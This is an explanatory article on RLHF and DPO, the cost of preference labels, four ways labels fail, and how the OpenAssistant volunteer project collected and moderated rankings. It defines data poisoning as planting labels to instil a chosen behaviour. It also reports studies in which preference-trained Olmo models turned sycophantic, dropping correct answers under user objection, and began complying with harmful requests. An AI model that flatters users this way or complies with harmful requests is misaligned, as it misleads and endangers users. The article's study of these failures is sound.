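# Democratised reinforcement learning from human feedback and the trustworthiness of low-cost preference data

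## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what does it mean to democratise it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of tuning a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce answers that people judge better. People compare pairs of the model's answers and record which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method is useful when good results are easier to recognise than to define. For example, most people can pick the better of two summaries, but few could define a good summary in code.

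Each recorded judgement is called a preference label, and the person who supplies it is called an annotator. Annotators may be paid workers, volunteers or ordinary users. They usually choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, but a label can also be a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer.

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 by training programs to play Atari games using people's choices between clips of play. Researchers applied it to language models from 2019, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made it famous. RLHF is now one part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after its initial training on web text. A newer part rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. RLHF still covers tone, style and other qualities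 that a program cannot check.

For some time, only a few companies could afford to collect preference labels on a large scale. Volunteers, universities and small firms now do RLHF too, often with the stated aim of "democratising" it. The word covers several different changes, and some of them mean that developers know much less about who supplied the labels.

### The pipeline, step by step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* is the standard account, in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The method starts with a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Such a model often only continues the text it is given. In an example from Lambert, the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B receives the opening words of a sentence about who was president of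 the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through post-training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, annotators write good answers to sample prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate those answers. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts. Imitation teaches the model the format of question and answer, but it shows only one good answer to each prompt, so the model doesn't learn which of two passable answers people would prefer or what to avoid.

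Comparisons supply that information. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and asked them to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Four ranked answers yield six pairs, and nine yield 36, so ranking is a quick way to gather labels. The comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts.

The developers then build a reward model, which gives any answer a score. They copy the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer, which normally produces the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Training on the comparisons raises the score for answers that annotators preferred and lowers it for those they rejected.

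The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to another set of prompts (31,000 in OpenAI's case), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This stage needs no human labels because the reward model's scores replace annotators' judgments.

A stand-in is reliable only on answers like those it learned from. If the language model drifts far from its starting point, it can reach odd answers that score well and that no annotator would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift, so that the quantity the model learns to maximise is

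score − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If tuning has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty on that answer is 2.3 times β. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which limits how far tuning can raise the score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the model may produce only a handful of high-scoring answers.

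The method attracted interest because annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### How choices become scores

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Most RLHF work takes it from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. If rA and rB are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

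P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a 50% predicted chance that A is preferred. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. OpenAI chose a zero point by shifting the scale so that the answers written by its annotators averaged zero.

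Training works backwards from the choices to the scores. For each pair the loss, a measure of error that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model currently scores A 1 point above B, which gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and the scores need only a small adjustment. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the label pulls on the gap almost three times as hard. The strength of the pull equals the probability the model gave to the option the annotator rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

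When many annotators judge the same pair, these pulls balance when the predicted probability equals the share of labels for A. If 73 of 100 labels favour A, the gap settles at 1, whatever led annotators to choose B in the other 27.

### The same labels without a reward model

Reinforcement learning is the difficult part of the process because it requires running several models at once and training is often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip it by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference labels.

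One algebraic step makes this possible. The objective above, score minus drift penalty, has an exact solution: the best model takes the starting probability of each answer, multiplies it by exp(score/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the score gives

score = β × log(probability now / probability at the start) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

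The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the language model's own probabilities:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−gap))], where gap = β × log(now/start, for the chosen answer) − β × log(now/start, for the rejected answer)

With β at 0.5, a gap of 1 means that tuning has multiplied the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's by 7.4. The change in an answer's probability now serves as its score, so the language model replaces the reward model.

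In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising text and responding in single-turn dialogues. According to Lambert, the first influential DPO models, including Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, came out some months after the paper, once their developers had found that the method needed a lower learning rate (smaller steps in training).

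DPO does not reduce the influence of the labels. Its updates give more weight to pairs that the model orders differently from the label. This is sensible when the label is right, but if the label is wrong and the model had ordered the pair correctly, the wrong label has a larger effect on the update than a correct one would have had.

### Why the labels carry the trust

The labels are this process's only source of information about what annotators want. The reward model is trained to fit the labels, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. With DPO, the language model is trained on the labels directly.

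When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately, and listed possible factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions were partly responsible. They had told annotators to reward humility about uncertain matters, which may have led annotators to favour hedged answers and the reward model to learn the same preference. If so, the model learned something its makers did not want without anyone making an ordinary mistake.

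Developers check their labels, but most of OpenAI's checks came before the labelling or consisted of more labelling. The company gave applicants a screening test, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. To save money, it collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons. When annotators judged the same material, they agreed about 73% of the time. The researchers also split the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

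That is decent evidence that the reward models had learned something more general than the habits of a few individuals. But it measures how well one set of recorded choices predicts another, so it would not reveal a bias common to all five groups. The evaluation of the finished model has the same limit. OpenAI asked a second set of contractors, who had supplied no training labels, to compare its answers with GPT-3's, and they favoured InstructGPT about as often as the first set had. Such a test would detect a model trained on nonsense, but it is much less likely to detect a fault confined to a rare topic, or a preference shared by both sets of contractors, who came from the same hiring platforms.

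The InstructGPT paper describes whose preferences the model reflects. Its annotators were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers who wrote the instructions and the customers who supplied prompts also influenced the labels. OpenAI knew who these people were and could talk to them. A project that gathers labels from anonymous volunteers, or buys them from strangers, runs the same pipeline without most of that knowledge.

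### Four things called "democratising"

In *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024) examined how papers at major machine learning and language processing conferences use the vocabulary of democracy. They found 213 papers that mentioned democratising something, of which 59% did not say how it would be achieved and 75% did not say what it was for. The word mostly meant easier access, and Subramonian and colleagues suggest that researchers who mean access should say "access".

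Seger, Ovadya and colleagues had reached a similar view in *Democratising AI* (2023), drawing on the public statements of AI companies. They distinguish between democratising AI's use, development, profits and governance. The first three are matters of access, and wider access may be good or bad. Governance concerns who decides how people build, share and use AI, and democratising it can conflict with widening access. If the public wanted a risky model restricted, for example, respecting that wish would mean fewer people could build on it.

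Democratisation has to be divided slightly differently for RLHF, because someone who supplies preference labels contributes to development and may also appear to take part in governance. In RLHF, the term covers four changes, and a project can make any one of them without the others.

Access to tools and computing lets more groups run the training. DPO is one such tool, and so is TRL, Hugging Face's software library, which anyone can use to train reward models and tune language models. Neither affects where the labels come from, so a start-up can use both and train on the opinions of its three founders. Rafailov and colleagues, who developed DPO, expected that practitioners would rather reuse public sets of labels than gather new ones.

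Access to data means that people outside the large companies can obtain the labels. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) released conversations and ratings from more than 13,500 volunteers under a permissive licence. That dataset was both open and drawn from a broad group of contributors, but open data can also come from a narrow group. If OpenAI had published the choices of its 40 contractors, the data would have been open but would still have represented the same narrow range of opinion.

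Collecting feedback from a wider public changes who the annotators are. PRISM, one of the participatory projects *CALMA* (2025) discusses, collected feedback from 1,500 people of varied backgrounds and showed that groups differ in what they want from a language model. A developer can learn about the public's preferences from results like these, but remains free to average, weight or ignore them.

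How much this achieves depends on the role the developer gives its annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may represent the population and have the authority to decide how the model should behave. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, partly because OpenAI tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Any additional annotators selected this way would still be applying the company's judgement.

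The roles also call for different checks. Testing annotators on items the designers have already answered makes sense if the annotators are extending the designers' judgement. But if they are supposed to represent the public, the same test removes the people whose views the exercise was meant to find.

Letting a wider public decide what the model should do is the rarest of the four. The best-known attempt is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). It builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a language model judges answers against a list of written principles, so that AI feedback replaces much of the human labelling. Members of the public proposed and voted on rules for the model's behaviour. The researchers used the votes to select rules, grouped and rewrote them as principles, and trained a model on the result. *C3AI* (2025) describes this sequence.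 The participants shaped the model's rules without having to label pairs of answers or have access to Anthropic's computers.

The legal article *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees an advantage in this approach, since people can read and debate written principles more easily than crowdworkers' opaque choices. It also identifies a drawback, which is that the majority's principles govern the model for everyone, including users who voted against them. The final list also did not come directly from the votes, because the researchers selected and rewrote the principles.

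Other exercises only consult the public. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that connects public input to decisions about AI, asked a demographically representative sample of 1,000 Americans what mattered most in making AI safe. According to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI committed to considering the findings and responding to them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, whose views the company compared with its Model Spec, the document that lays out how its models should behave. The respondents largely agreed with the document. Where they did not, OpenAI decided which changes to accept and made some.

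In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) regard such efforts, including Collective Constitutional AI, as promising first steps and propose a scale of levels for judging how democratic a process is. Coyne is more wary, because a company that presents its annotators as independent experts or public representatives while keeping control of the outcome may appear to hand over responsibility for the model's behaviour that it still holds.

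Opening feedback to more people matters most for the trustworthiness of labels, because it brings in annotators whom the developer does not know. Some of them may have their own reasons for wanting the model to change.

### Four ways for labels to fail

In the earlier example, a hundred labels split 73 to 27 in favour of answer A. The reward model ends up with the same gap of 1 in each of the following cases, although the annotators' intentions differ.

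- Honest disagreement: 27 people really do think B is better. Their tastes or values may differ from the majority's, or they may have understood the task differently. Coyne notes that OpenAI asked annotators to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. These labels are accurate reports, and the failure, if there is one, lies in treating them as errors or averaging them away.
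- Careless or automated work: everyone would prefer A after reading both answers, but 54 of the hundred clicked at random, and half of those clicks landed on B. The annotators wanted to finish or to get paid, and had no designs on the model. Wrong labels that follow no plan, honest slips included, are label noise. Work that an annotator hands to a script or a chatbot belongs in this group as well, although its errors can follow a pattern.
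- Strategic misreporting: 27 people think A is the better answer but mark B, because B is shorter and they want the model to write less. They give labels that differ from their real preference on this pair in order to move the trained model towards what they prefer overall.
- Data poisoning: 27 labels come from someone who is planting false judgements so that the trained model acquires a behaviour of the attacker's choosing. Whether A or B is the better answer is of no interest to the attacker, except as a means to that end.

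Different failures can produce labels that look identical, so a remedy for one may make another worse. Collecting more labels for each pair helps against random clicking but does little against people who all skew their labels in the same direction. Removing annotators who often disagree with the majority will catch some careless workers but also remove honest people with unusual views.

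## Which parts of the process have become cheap, and which have not?

In 2026 a small team can get a language model and the software to tune it free of charge, and can rent the computing power for a modest tuning run for tens of dollars. Human preference labels still cost about a dollar each or more, and checking their quality can cost as much as buying them.

### Models, software and computing

Companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights (trained parameters) of their models, which anyone can download and run. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) calls these releases "open weights" and keeps "open source" for those that also include training data and code, such as those from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). A downloaded chat model has usually been through preference training already, and a team can see the labels behind it only if the release is open source.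 A team can avoid inheriting those labels by starting from a pretrained (base) model. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, announced five fully open base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, intended for modest computing budgets.

Training software is free too. The options include TRL and OpenRLHF, which is built for reinforcement learning across many chips, and Ai2 publishes the code and settings it uses for its own models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a study of preference data for small models, mainly used TRL, with baseline data from a public Ai2 dataset and settings close to those Ai2 published.

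Computing became cheaper partly through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters, but LoRA keeps them fixed and trains a small number of added ones. This reduces the hardware needed and therefore the cost (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Several companies now sell LoRA training as a hosted service, priced by the token (a word or fragment of a word). Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists $0.44 per million training tokens for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, $1.46 for the newer Qwen3.5-9B, and $32 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Prices vary between sellers, and Prime Intellect's *Models & Pricing* lists Qwen3.5-9B at $0.60.

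If each answer and its prompt together run to 600 tokens, a small project with 10,000 comparisons of two answers has 12 million tokens of training data. DPO also needs the starting model's probabilities for the same text, which at most doubles the bill. At these prices, one pass over the data then costs about $11 with Qwen3-8B, $35 with Qwen3.5-9B and $768 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers usually need several runs to find good settings, and reinforcement learning adds the cost of generating fresh answers. A team that rents training this way must also trust the service not to tamper with the run.

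Many universities and companies can still afford to tune every parameter of a larger model on rented chips. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on Ai2's main model family, preference training took 16 to 32 Nvidia H100 chips for the 7-billion-parameter models and 64 to 128 for the 32-billion-parameter model. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an October price of $2.74 per chip-hour in transactions and a median advertised price of $3.53. At the lower price, 32 chips cost about $88 an hour, or $2,100 a day.

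### Where a small team can get labels

Public preference datasets are free. Some contain human judgements, such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Others are synthetic, meaning language models produced the labels. Lambert credits UltraFeedback, the first prominent synthetic preference dataset, with starting the boom in DPO. Its makers had a language model rate several answers to each prompt, then paired the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Newer synthetic sets include Ai2's Tülu 3 and Dolci. Users can read every pair in a public dataset, but they know only as much about the annotators as the publisher chose to record.

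Volunteers work for free, but somebody has to recruit them, run the website and moderate their submissions. OpenAssistant shows that collecting data from volunteers can reach a large scale. An organiser can see what each account contributes but usually has to rely on what volunteers say about who they are.

Crowd platforms give a buyer quick access to many paid workers. Digital Divide Data, a company that sells annotation, quotes well under a dollar to several dollars for a general comparison, while Lambert puts the 2026 price at about $1 or more. The buyer typically sees an account number, a stated country and a record of past work, but these don't rule out that the worker gave the task to a chatbot.

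Pay for this work varies widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from platforms' public advertisements, lists rates for the four weeks to 4 December 2026. For work in English, the median advertised rate ranged from $12 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $160 on the highest. These are offers to workers, so they exclude the platform's margin and may differ from what people end up earning.

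For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet employees and contractors, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers. The median respondent earned $15 an hour, and only 30% were paid for time spent waiting for tasks. The findings on training and time limits are more worrying for buyers of labels. Of the respondents, 87% said their employers regularly gave them tasks without enough training, and more than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey is small and did not measure the quality of the labels, but the conditions it describes would lead even conscientious workers to make mistakes.

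Buyers go to specialist vendors for expert judgement. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes companies such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier as middlemen that recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists to train models for the large AI companies, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. But a high price is a poor guide to expertise. AITraining.jobs found that the median offer for law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents was $300 an hour at Surge and $24 at Volga Partners. Part of that gap may reflect different tasks or qualifications, so a buyer would have to ask about both.

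The size of the order may put off a small team more than the price per label. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, as a smaller one. Vendors have a limited supply of annotators and favour customers with large budgets or famous names. Some have failed to deliver what they agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Buyers can negotiate the instructions and inspect each weekly batch, but the vendor recruits the annotators, so buyers depend on the vendor's account of who the experts are. The standard terms often forbid publishing the data, so outsiders can't check it.

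A team with a working product can also ask its own users for feedback. Each click costs almost nothing, and some training methods accept a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down as well as paired comparisons. The team knows which account clicked and that account's past activity, but not why the person clicked.

The cheapest labels made to order come from AI feedback. Lambert puts a judgement from a leading model at under $0.01, and prices are still falling. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price paid for large models' tokens fell 39% in a month, even as chip rental rose. A team buying AI labels chooses the model and writes its instructions, so the team knows exactly which annotator did the work and can run the same comparison again. But an AI judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI labels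 have less noise than human labels but more bias.

Some teams combine AI and human labelling. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels the whole dataset, and people correct the labels that a reward model picks out as probably wrong. This saves money on the easy cases but relies on the reward model to find the hard ones.

### A fully open recipe with no human labels

The openly documented Olmo 3 project used 150,000 preference pairs for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, 200,000 for the 32-billion one and 260,000 for the 7-billion model that answers without long reasoning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the last of these sets, in which no person judged any of the pairs.

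For 125,000 of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. No AI judge compared the answers, so the label records only which model wrote each one. This technique, called delta learning, assumes that the larger model's answer is usually better and that the tuned model can learn from the difference. For another 125,000 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 were synthetic multi-turn conversations.

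At $1 each, human labels for the full set would have cost $260,000, whereas 125,000 AI judgements at under a cent each cost less than $1,250. Japan's LLM-jp project also trains with DPO, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) accompanies public preference datasets for the project's 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models. NVIDIA still pays for human labels from Scale AI, which it mixes with AI feedback. Lambert advises beginners to try AI feedback first but expects larger operations to add human labels eventually. Lambert also notes that leading companies still regard their human data as a competitive advantage.

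### What 10,000 comparisons cost

tianpan.co's *Preference Data on a Budget* (2026), a practitioner's guide, suggests that 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs are enough for a small team to start with. This is a rule of thumb and not an experimental result, but 10,000 is a convenient number for a budget.

Four minutes of work costs $1 at $15 an hour and $10 at $150 an hour. These figures match the lower and upper prices that Lambert gives for human data, so the table uses $1 for a crowd label and $10 for an expert label. For AI feedback, it uses Lambert's upper limit of one cent.

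| Source of labels | Price per label | One label per comparison | Three labels per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | $1 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Experts | $10 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| AI feedback | $0.01 | $100 | $300 |

Even the cheapest human option costs roughly 300 times as much as a training pass with Qwen3.5-9B. The table excludes vendors' minimum orders and the time spent writing instructions and managing the work.

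Whether the second and third labels are worth buying depends on the kind of error. If each annotator is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time, so the extra $20,000 for crowd labels roughly halves the error rate. The extra labels do very little to correct a bias that all three annotators share. AI feedback has the same problem, because asking one model three times mostly produces the same label. Three different models are a better use of $300, provided that they don't share the same faults.

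### Knowing whether the labels are any good

The obvious way to check the labels is to have someone trustworthy judge the pairs again. At four minutes each, the 260,000 pairs in the Olmo 3 set would take one person more than 17,000 hours, or over eight years of full-time work. Judging a random sample of 400 pairs would take about 27 hours and would estimate how often the reviewer disagrees with the original labels to within five percentage points.

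A reviewer who disputes 30% of the labels may have found no errors, though, because the tianpan.co guide expects honest annotators to agree on only 60–75% of comparisons. A sample can also miss rare faults. If 10 of 10,000 pairs are bad, a sample of 400 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of them.

Some faults do not appear in any individual preference pair. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. They asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer, then challenged it with 11 differently worded objections. The model gave way 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Only 4% of the training examples had more than one turn. A user corrected a fact in only 11 examples, and none of those showed the fault.

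The cause was the choice of models used to write the answers. Qwen3-32B gives way to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and training on the contrast between them seems to have passed on this difference along with the difference in quality. The rate reached 35% when the researchers trained on the delta-learning pairs alone, and fell to 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly across the whole set and that reading the data more carefully would not have helped.

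Other faults are easier to locate. In *probe based data attribution*, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, examined OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model that had begun to comply with some harmful requests after preference training. Goodfire used a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) to find the preference pairs responsible. Removing them reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were the wrong way round. Filtering is not always so effective. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested four families of methods on 25,000 fine-tuning examples and got poor results.

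Ordinary test scores also give little warning of bad labels. According to Goodfire's *predictive data debugging*, training on Dolci or the Tülu 3 preference set improved models' general performance but made them more likely to answer harmful requests. A team that looked only at the general scores would have concluded that the labels were good. Ai2 describes another side effect Goodfire found, which hardly anyone would have thought to test for. Dolci made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills the fish in a pond.

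Goodfire could trace these effects because it had specialists to do the work and because Ai2 had published the individual preference pairs, the intermediate versions of the model, the training settings and a standard set of tests. A small team that downloads a preference set usually has neither the specialists nor these materials. Yet testing for unexpected behaviour takes about as much work whether the labels cost $100 or $500,000.

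A large buyer also receives labels in batches, so it can throw out bad early ones and change the instructions for the next batch. Someone reusing a dataset from 2023 can't ask its annotators what they meant or send the work back. The answers in that dataset also come from models other than the one being trained. Lambert argues that preference data works best when it compares answers from the model in training or a closely related one, so even accurate labels may be less useful to the team that reuses them.

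People who reuse a preference dataset can be wrong even about whether humans labeled it. *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a cleaned version of UltraFeedback as "high-quality, human-labeled preference data", although a language model supplied UltraFeedback's ratings. A team that makes this mistake could look for careless workers instead of the consistent biases of an AI judge. Good documentation would prevent the mistake, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that very few open models come with fully open human preference data and an account of how their developers collected it.

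## How did a volunteer project collect preference data in the open?

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. It was one of the few to publish both its human preference data and a detailed account of how it collected them. During 2023, members of the public used its website to write conversations with an imaginary assistant, check one another's messages and rank alternative replies. The first release, in April, contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages, 461,292 quality ratings and 10,968 complete conversation trees, in which an opening prompt branches into alternative replies and follow-ups. More than 13,500 volunteers took part.

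According to The Decoder, the project's founders were Andreas Köpf, Yannic Kilcher, Huu Nguyen and Christoph Schuhmann. Kilcher, who runs a popular YouTube channel on machine learning, said on Super Data Science Podcast's *SDS 733* (2023) that the project began because they wanted to replicate ChatGPT. The founders took the InstructGPT paper as their guide and concluded that the open-source world mainly lacked the data. Hahn reports in *OpenAssistant* that LAION, the association whose image datasets helped make Stable Diffusion possible, backed the project. Several companies donated computing, and the volunteers were unpaid.

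### One task at a time

The website split the work into short tasks, so that a volunteer who left after five minutes still contributed something usable. People could write an opening prompt, continue a conversation as the user or as the assistant, label a message, or rank several replies to the same message. Kilcher and colleagues count more than 625,000 completed tasks. That is probably the source of the "600k human-generated data points" announced by Kilcher (2023), in *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*

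Volunteers wrote so many prompts that the organisers held a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 trees in the first release, 52,159 were single prompts still in the lottery. The complete trees contained 92,365 messages, a little over half of all messages in the release.

Each tree passed through a series of states. Under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues published, three reviewers checked each new prompt. If they judged it spam or unsuitable, the software abandoned the tree as "low-grade". Otherwise the tree entered a growing state, and the software handed out tasks until the tree reached its target of nine messages. Three people reviewed each reply, and each set of alternative replies needed three rankings. Moderators could halt a tree at any point, and the software halted one if more than 25 people declined to reply to a message.

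Reviewers marked whether a message was spam and whether it broke the guidelines, for example by containing hate speech or someone's personal information. They could also rate its quality, creativity, politeness and other traits on five-point scales. The software deleted messages that several users had marked as spam, and moderators looked at those that broke other rules. If the acceptance threshold of 0.6 was the share of favourable reviews, two careless reviewers out of three could let a bad message through.

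The rankings supplied the preference labels for the reward models. Under the guidelines, volunteers had to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and ignore their personal beliefs and the length of the reply. They had to rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct one but above a wrong one. In Coyne's terms, ranking by these rules is closer to extending the designers' judgement than to representing the public, although volunteers could propose changes to the guidelines.

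### Turning several rankings into one

People often ranked the same replies differently, so Kilcher and colleagues merged the rankings to avoid relying on any one person's taste. They used a variant of ranked pairs, an election method that T. N. Tideman published in 1987. Ranked pairs counts how many people prefer each option to each other option, then accepts the resulting preferences one at a time, starting with the most widely held and skipping any that contradict those already accepted.

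Suppose nine people rank replies A, B and C. Four choose the order A, B, C; three choose B, C, A; and two choose C, A, B. The counts are:

| Preference | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 7 | 2 |
| A over B | 6 | 3 |
| C over A | 5 | 4 |

The majorities form a circle, since A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ranked pairs accepts "B over C" first and then "A over B". These place A above C, so the method skips "C over A". The merged order is A, B, C.

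The reward model then trains on every pair of replies with different ranks, including a label here that A is better than C, even though five of the nine people thought the opposite. Merging also discards the size of each majority. With nine separate labels, a 5–4 split would lead to a score gap of only 0.22 under the Bradley-Terry model. A merged label is the same whether the vote was 5–4 or 9–0, and training on it keeps pushing the two scores apart.

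Ranked pairs had less data in practice than in this example. With only three rankers, the majorities can form a circle only if each is two to one, so all are equally strong and the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties. The published settings, which changed over the course of the project, allowed at most two replies to each message. With two replies and three rankers, the method is just a majority vote. Every ranker also counts equally, whereas some statistical methods give more weight to annotators with a better record. One person clicking at random decides the result only when the other two disagree.

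### Points, moderators and the Trollboard

Volunteers earned points for completing tasks, with more for the harder ones. Much of the credit for a reply came later, if other users judged that it wasn't spam and ranked it highly. The writer could lose points if other users marked the reply as spam or voted it down. This discouraged people from writing filler to collect points, but it didn't deter vandals who didn't care about their score. Someone who wrote fluent but false answers could also do well if reviewers didn't check the facts. The guidelines asked reviewers to research a reply's accuracy and to skip it if they could not judge it, but the software could not detect whether they did.

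The only examples of deferred points that Kilcher and colleagues give are for written replies. A volunteer who ranked replies at random left nothing for other users to read and mark down. Paid projects often look for such people with gold questions (test items with known answers), but Kilcher and colleagues do not describe using any.

Daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards displayed the points. They gave committed volunteers a reason to return, but they rewarded quantity and did not screen anyone out. Competitive users could easily earn points by pasting in ChatGPT's answers, which the guidelines forbade. The organisers banned users they caught doing this and deleted their contributions. They also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", which could catch people who pasted without reading but not those who deleted the phrase first.

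Human moderators could remove a single message or everything a user had written. They were well placed to deal with abuse, personal information and obvious trolling, but there were too few of them to read everything, so they relied on users to report problems. They also had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. Kilcher and colleagues found it effective. It exposes a persistent nuisance who uses one account, but is likely to miss someone who spreads the same behaviour over many. Honest people with unpopular opinions could also appear on it, so moderators still had to read the messages before acting.

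These checks dealt mainly with bad writing. They could not detect strategic misreporting in the rankings, and a patient attacker whose messages seemed helpful would have earned points.

Publishing the data only partly made up for this. In OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, each message's record contains an anonymous ID for its writer, its merged rank, and the average value of each label with the number of people who gave it. Someone reusing the data can remove a suspicious writer's messages, but cannot use these records to find a suspicious ranker or merge the rankings differently.

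### How well the checks worked

To test the moderation, Kilcher and colleagues ran Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, on 74,781 messages in five languages. The 3,422 deleted messages scored higher on average than the retained ones in all six categories. Deleted messages averaged 1.39% for sexually explicit content and 1.97% for obscenity, compared with 0.18% and 0.57% for retained messages.

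This is good evidence that the volunteers and moderators removed much of the offensive material, but it doesn't show that the remaining answers were true or the rankings careful, because a polite falsehood gets a low toxicity score. Even the deleted messages had low average toxicity scores, so most deletions may have had little to do with toxicity. Kilcher and colleagues mention factual errors and poor grammar as possible reasons, and the notes to the second release add that messages often had the wrong language tag.

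The volunteers were less varied than their number suggests. A few heavy users wrote a large share of the messages, so their interests and values probably count for more in the data. In a survey, 89.1% of respondents identified as male, and the median age was 26. However, only 270 people answered, about 2% of the volunteers, and the organisers recruited them through an announcement on the project's Discord chat server. The figures therefore describe active members of that community better than they describe all contributors.

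Over 95% of the same respondents were glad to have taken part, but fewer, about 59%, agreed that the messages they rated or ranked were of really high quality, and 11% disagreed. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have entered text automatically and that their filters cannot have removed all the text generated by ChatGPT.

### Did the rankings produce a better model?

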